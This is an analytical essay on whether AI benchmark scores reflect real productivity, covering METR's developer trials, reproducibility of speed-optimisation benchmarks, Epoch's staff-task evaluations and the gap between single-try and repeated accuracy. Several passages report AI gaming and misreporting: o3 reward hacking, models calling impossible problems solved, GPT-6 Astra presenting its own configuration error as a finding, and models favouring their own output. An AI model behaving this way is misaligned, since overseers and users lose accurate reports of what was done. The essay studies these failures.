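A patch that needs repair can still save time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested whether AI tools save developers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with them (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards they still believed the tools had cut their time by 20 per cent.

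A simple calculation shows how a respectable test score and a slowdown can go together. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand, checking an agent's patch takes $c$ minutes, and the patch is good enough with probability $p$. If the developer throws away bad patches and starts again, the expected time is

$$c+(1-p)T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $c<pT$. With a 60-minute task, 20 minutes of checking and a 50 per cent chance of a good patch, the developer needs 50 minutes on average and saves ten. If maintainers would accept only half of the patches that pass the tests, $p$ falls to 25 per cent, the average rises to 65 minutes, and the same agent costs the developer five. Repairing bad patches instead of discarding them makes the loss smaller. METR suggested a similar link in its 2025 comparison: tests may exaggerate how useful agents are because people often give them work that no test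 can fully check.

The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to people who already knew their code very well. METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. By then many developers would not take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but it couldn't tell by how much, so it changed the trial's design.

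### Reference solutions that did not reproduce

In some newer software benchmarks, agents must make a working program run faster. The scorer times the agent's version against the original program and a human expert's reference patch. Timings vary with the processor and whatever else the machine is doing, so the experts' own patches might not pass if they were timed again.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the reference patches for 740 tasks from three benchmarks. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

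| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster than the original program in all 12 runs | Reference met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Requiring success in all twelve runs is strict, since a patch with an independent 95 per cent chance of success in each run would pass only 54 per cent of the time. But that strictness doesn't explain SWE-Perf's results. Its typical reference patch changed the running time by 0.03 per cent, while timings varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs, so most of its tasks had hardly any improvement for an agent to match. The typical patches in the other two benchmarks more than halved the running time.

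The scoring rules also affected the rankings. Eight agents appeared on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs. SWE-fficiency's rule penalises very slow results so heavily that an agent's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight in its score. A harmonic mean, for instance, has this kind of effect. Suppose an agent matches the expert's speed on 90 tasks out of 100 and reaches a twentieth of it on the other ten. The ordinary average is 0.905, but the harmonic mean is

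$$\frac{100}{90\times 1+10\times 20}\approx 0.34,$$

and the ten bad tasks account for 69 per cent of the sum in the denominator. Such a rule makes sense for someone who can't tolerate a single disaster. Someone who would simply discard the slow versions should prefer a different one.

In the same data, at least one of ten submitted agents matched or beat the expert on 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with stable references, and at least one beat the original program on all but one task. A company that can time ten attempts and keep the fastest would get more from these agents than any single leaderboard score implies.

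### Level on the index, 17 points apart

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also tested models on its own staff's work, which is a slower kind of evaluation. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

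People graded the results against the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so its report would have passed an editor who checked only for a clear main finding.

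*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first on Epoch's index, but Fable averaged about 82 per cent on the hand-graded work and Astra 65. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

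Fable was probably better at this kind of work, but the size of its 17-point lead is very uncertain. The October round had 11 tasks. If the November round was about as large, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 30. Luck also affects the scores because each task was attempted only once. The tasks come from one small research organisation, and other employers may have different ideas of what makes a good chart or a promising experiment.

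Epoch also lowers the averages through its choice of tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the evaluation informative, but the score then leaves out work that AI already does.

The models ranked in the opposite order on a different collection of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance, which their firm, SemiAnalysis, had prepared with 14 specialised companies. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. Both results can be right, because the two collections cover different work. Epoch's staff, for example, don't design chips. Mowshowitz's account of Astra also fits both results. He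 says it can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative, though people who write in about a new model aren't a random sample.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks score one attempt at each question, but an employer wants a task done properly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google measured the difference using 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

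If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. A model with 97 per cent accuracy would be right five times in a row on 86 per cent of the questions, and 20 times in a row on only 54 per cent.

Real tries aren't independent, because some questions are harder for a given model than others. Let $q$ be the model's chance of answering a particular question, which varies from one question to the next with an average of $p$. The probability of being right twice on the same question is then

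$$\mathbb E[q^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(q).$$

If $q$ is 0.97 for every question, the variance is zero and the model succeeds on both of two tries for 94 per cent of questions. If the model always gets 97 questions in 100 right and always fails the other three, it succeeds on 97 per cent however many times it tries. Both models have the same single-try accuracy, but the second is much easier to work with because its user can learn which three questions not to give it. The fall from about 97 to 86 per cent means that the best models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong on roughly one question in nine.

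Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already failed, so these models are probably more consistent on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

Long tasks raise the same problem within a single attempt. If a job has 50 steps and an agent does each correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would have a 61 per cent chance of making no errors, assuming errors are independent. If it also noticed and repaired nine in ten of its errors, it would finish correctly 95 per cent of the time. But a wrong assumption at the second step can spoil all the later ones. Researchers therefore can't work out an agent's reliability on a long job from its accuracy on short ones, and have to run the long job several times.

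In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models each made five attempts at about 100 programming tasks, which experts had written for codebases the models didn't know. Partial success was normal. Of the 699 combinations of model and task, only 26 earned full credit on every attempt, and only 14 earned nothing on every attempt.

Whether this matters depends on how easily the user can check the result. If an agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, it has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. That is excellent for a user with a reliable test for picking out a successful attempt, but a user who has to accept the first answer has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a correct one.

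### Working for the grader

In earlier decades, researchers overfitted to a test by keeping whatever raised the score. A capable agent can now raise its score during the test itself by satisfying the grader without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed because the model had full access to the scoring method in the first set.

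The behaviour can be less deliberate than that. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognised that a problem had no solution and still reported it as solved. An evaluation that rewards any confident, complete answer would miss this. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user asked for.

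Many evaluations now use one model to grade another's work, but these grades can be unreliable. In Epoch's November study, models rated their own output above better work by people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that an automated judge greatly overestimated how often AI had matched a professional. Human grading is slow and expensive, but there is no good substitute yet when the work is open-ended.

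### Where scores do track useful work

The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that paid freelancers had already completed. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5 per cent). Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8 per cent).

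Some of the increase came from a better set-up. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the agents could work on each project for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The three Fable 5 examples the Center published would still not have passed as finished work. But conventional benchmark scores rose over the same months, as we would expect if they measured something that freelance clients also pay for.

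The models also rank in the same order across tests. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on the freelance projects by 15.8 to 6.3 per cent. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses automated tests for scoring, it beat the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro by 80.3 to 58.6, and on Epoch's index it led that model by two points. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on multi-step office work in simulated company systems, such as personnel and customer-service databases, and checked the final state of the records. Fable 5 led again, with 51 per cent to GPT-5.5's 47. It therefore led on four very different tests, but the size of its lead varied. Its success rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's on freelance work and barely higher on office work.

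Scores for separate subjects can be more useful than an overall rank. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software. When GPT-6 Astra's successor later came first on GDPx, software engineering was its weak point too.

A harder benchmark can often still separate strong models that have nearly mastered an easier one. Two of the models tested in *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark drawn from materials research and development, had scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent on an older set of questions, but were 18.7 points apart on the new problems. On 73 per cent of the problems that could distinguish between models, those that did well on the rest of the test also tended to do better, so the test seems to measure a fairly consistent ability.

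Economic evidence is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark contains tasks that professionals consider typical of their jobs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price list. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, while the effect on the economy remained small. He takes this as a sign that the benchmark leaves out much of the work. That is plausible, because GDPval supplies the files and a clear request, while an employee often has to find out what the customer wants first. But companies also take years to reorganise around a new tool, so the economic effect would probably be small for a while even if the scores measured ability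 perfectly.

Scores should be most reliable where an automatic check covers everything the user wants. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a result in seconds, with the search for better battery materials. A model may accurately predict how well a material conducts ions, but somebody still has to make the material, which can take months, and then interpret the measurements. Most scientific benchmarks test only the prediction. Bisht and colleagues conclude that today's systems are useful collaborators but not independent scientists, at least in fields that depend on physical experiments.

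Even a good benchmark in the right field may not show which of two similarly strong models to use. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the task scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. A software team that tried both models on a few dozen of its own past tasks could find a clear favourite that the overall scores would not show.
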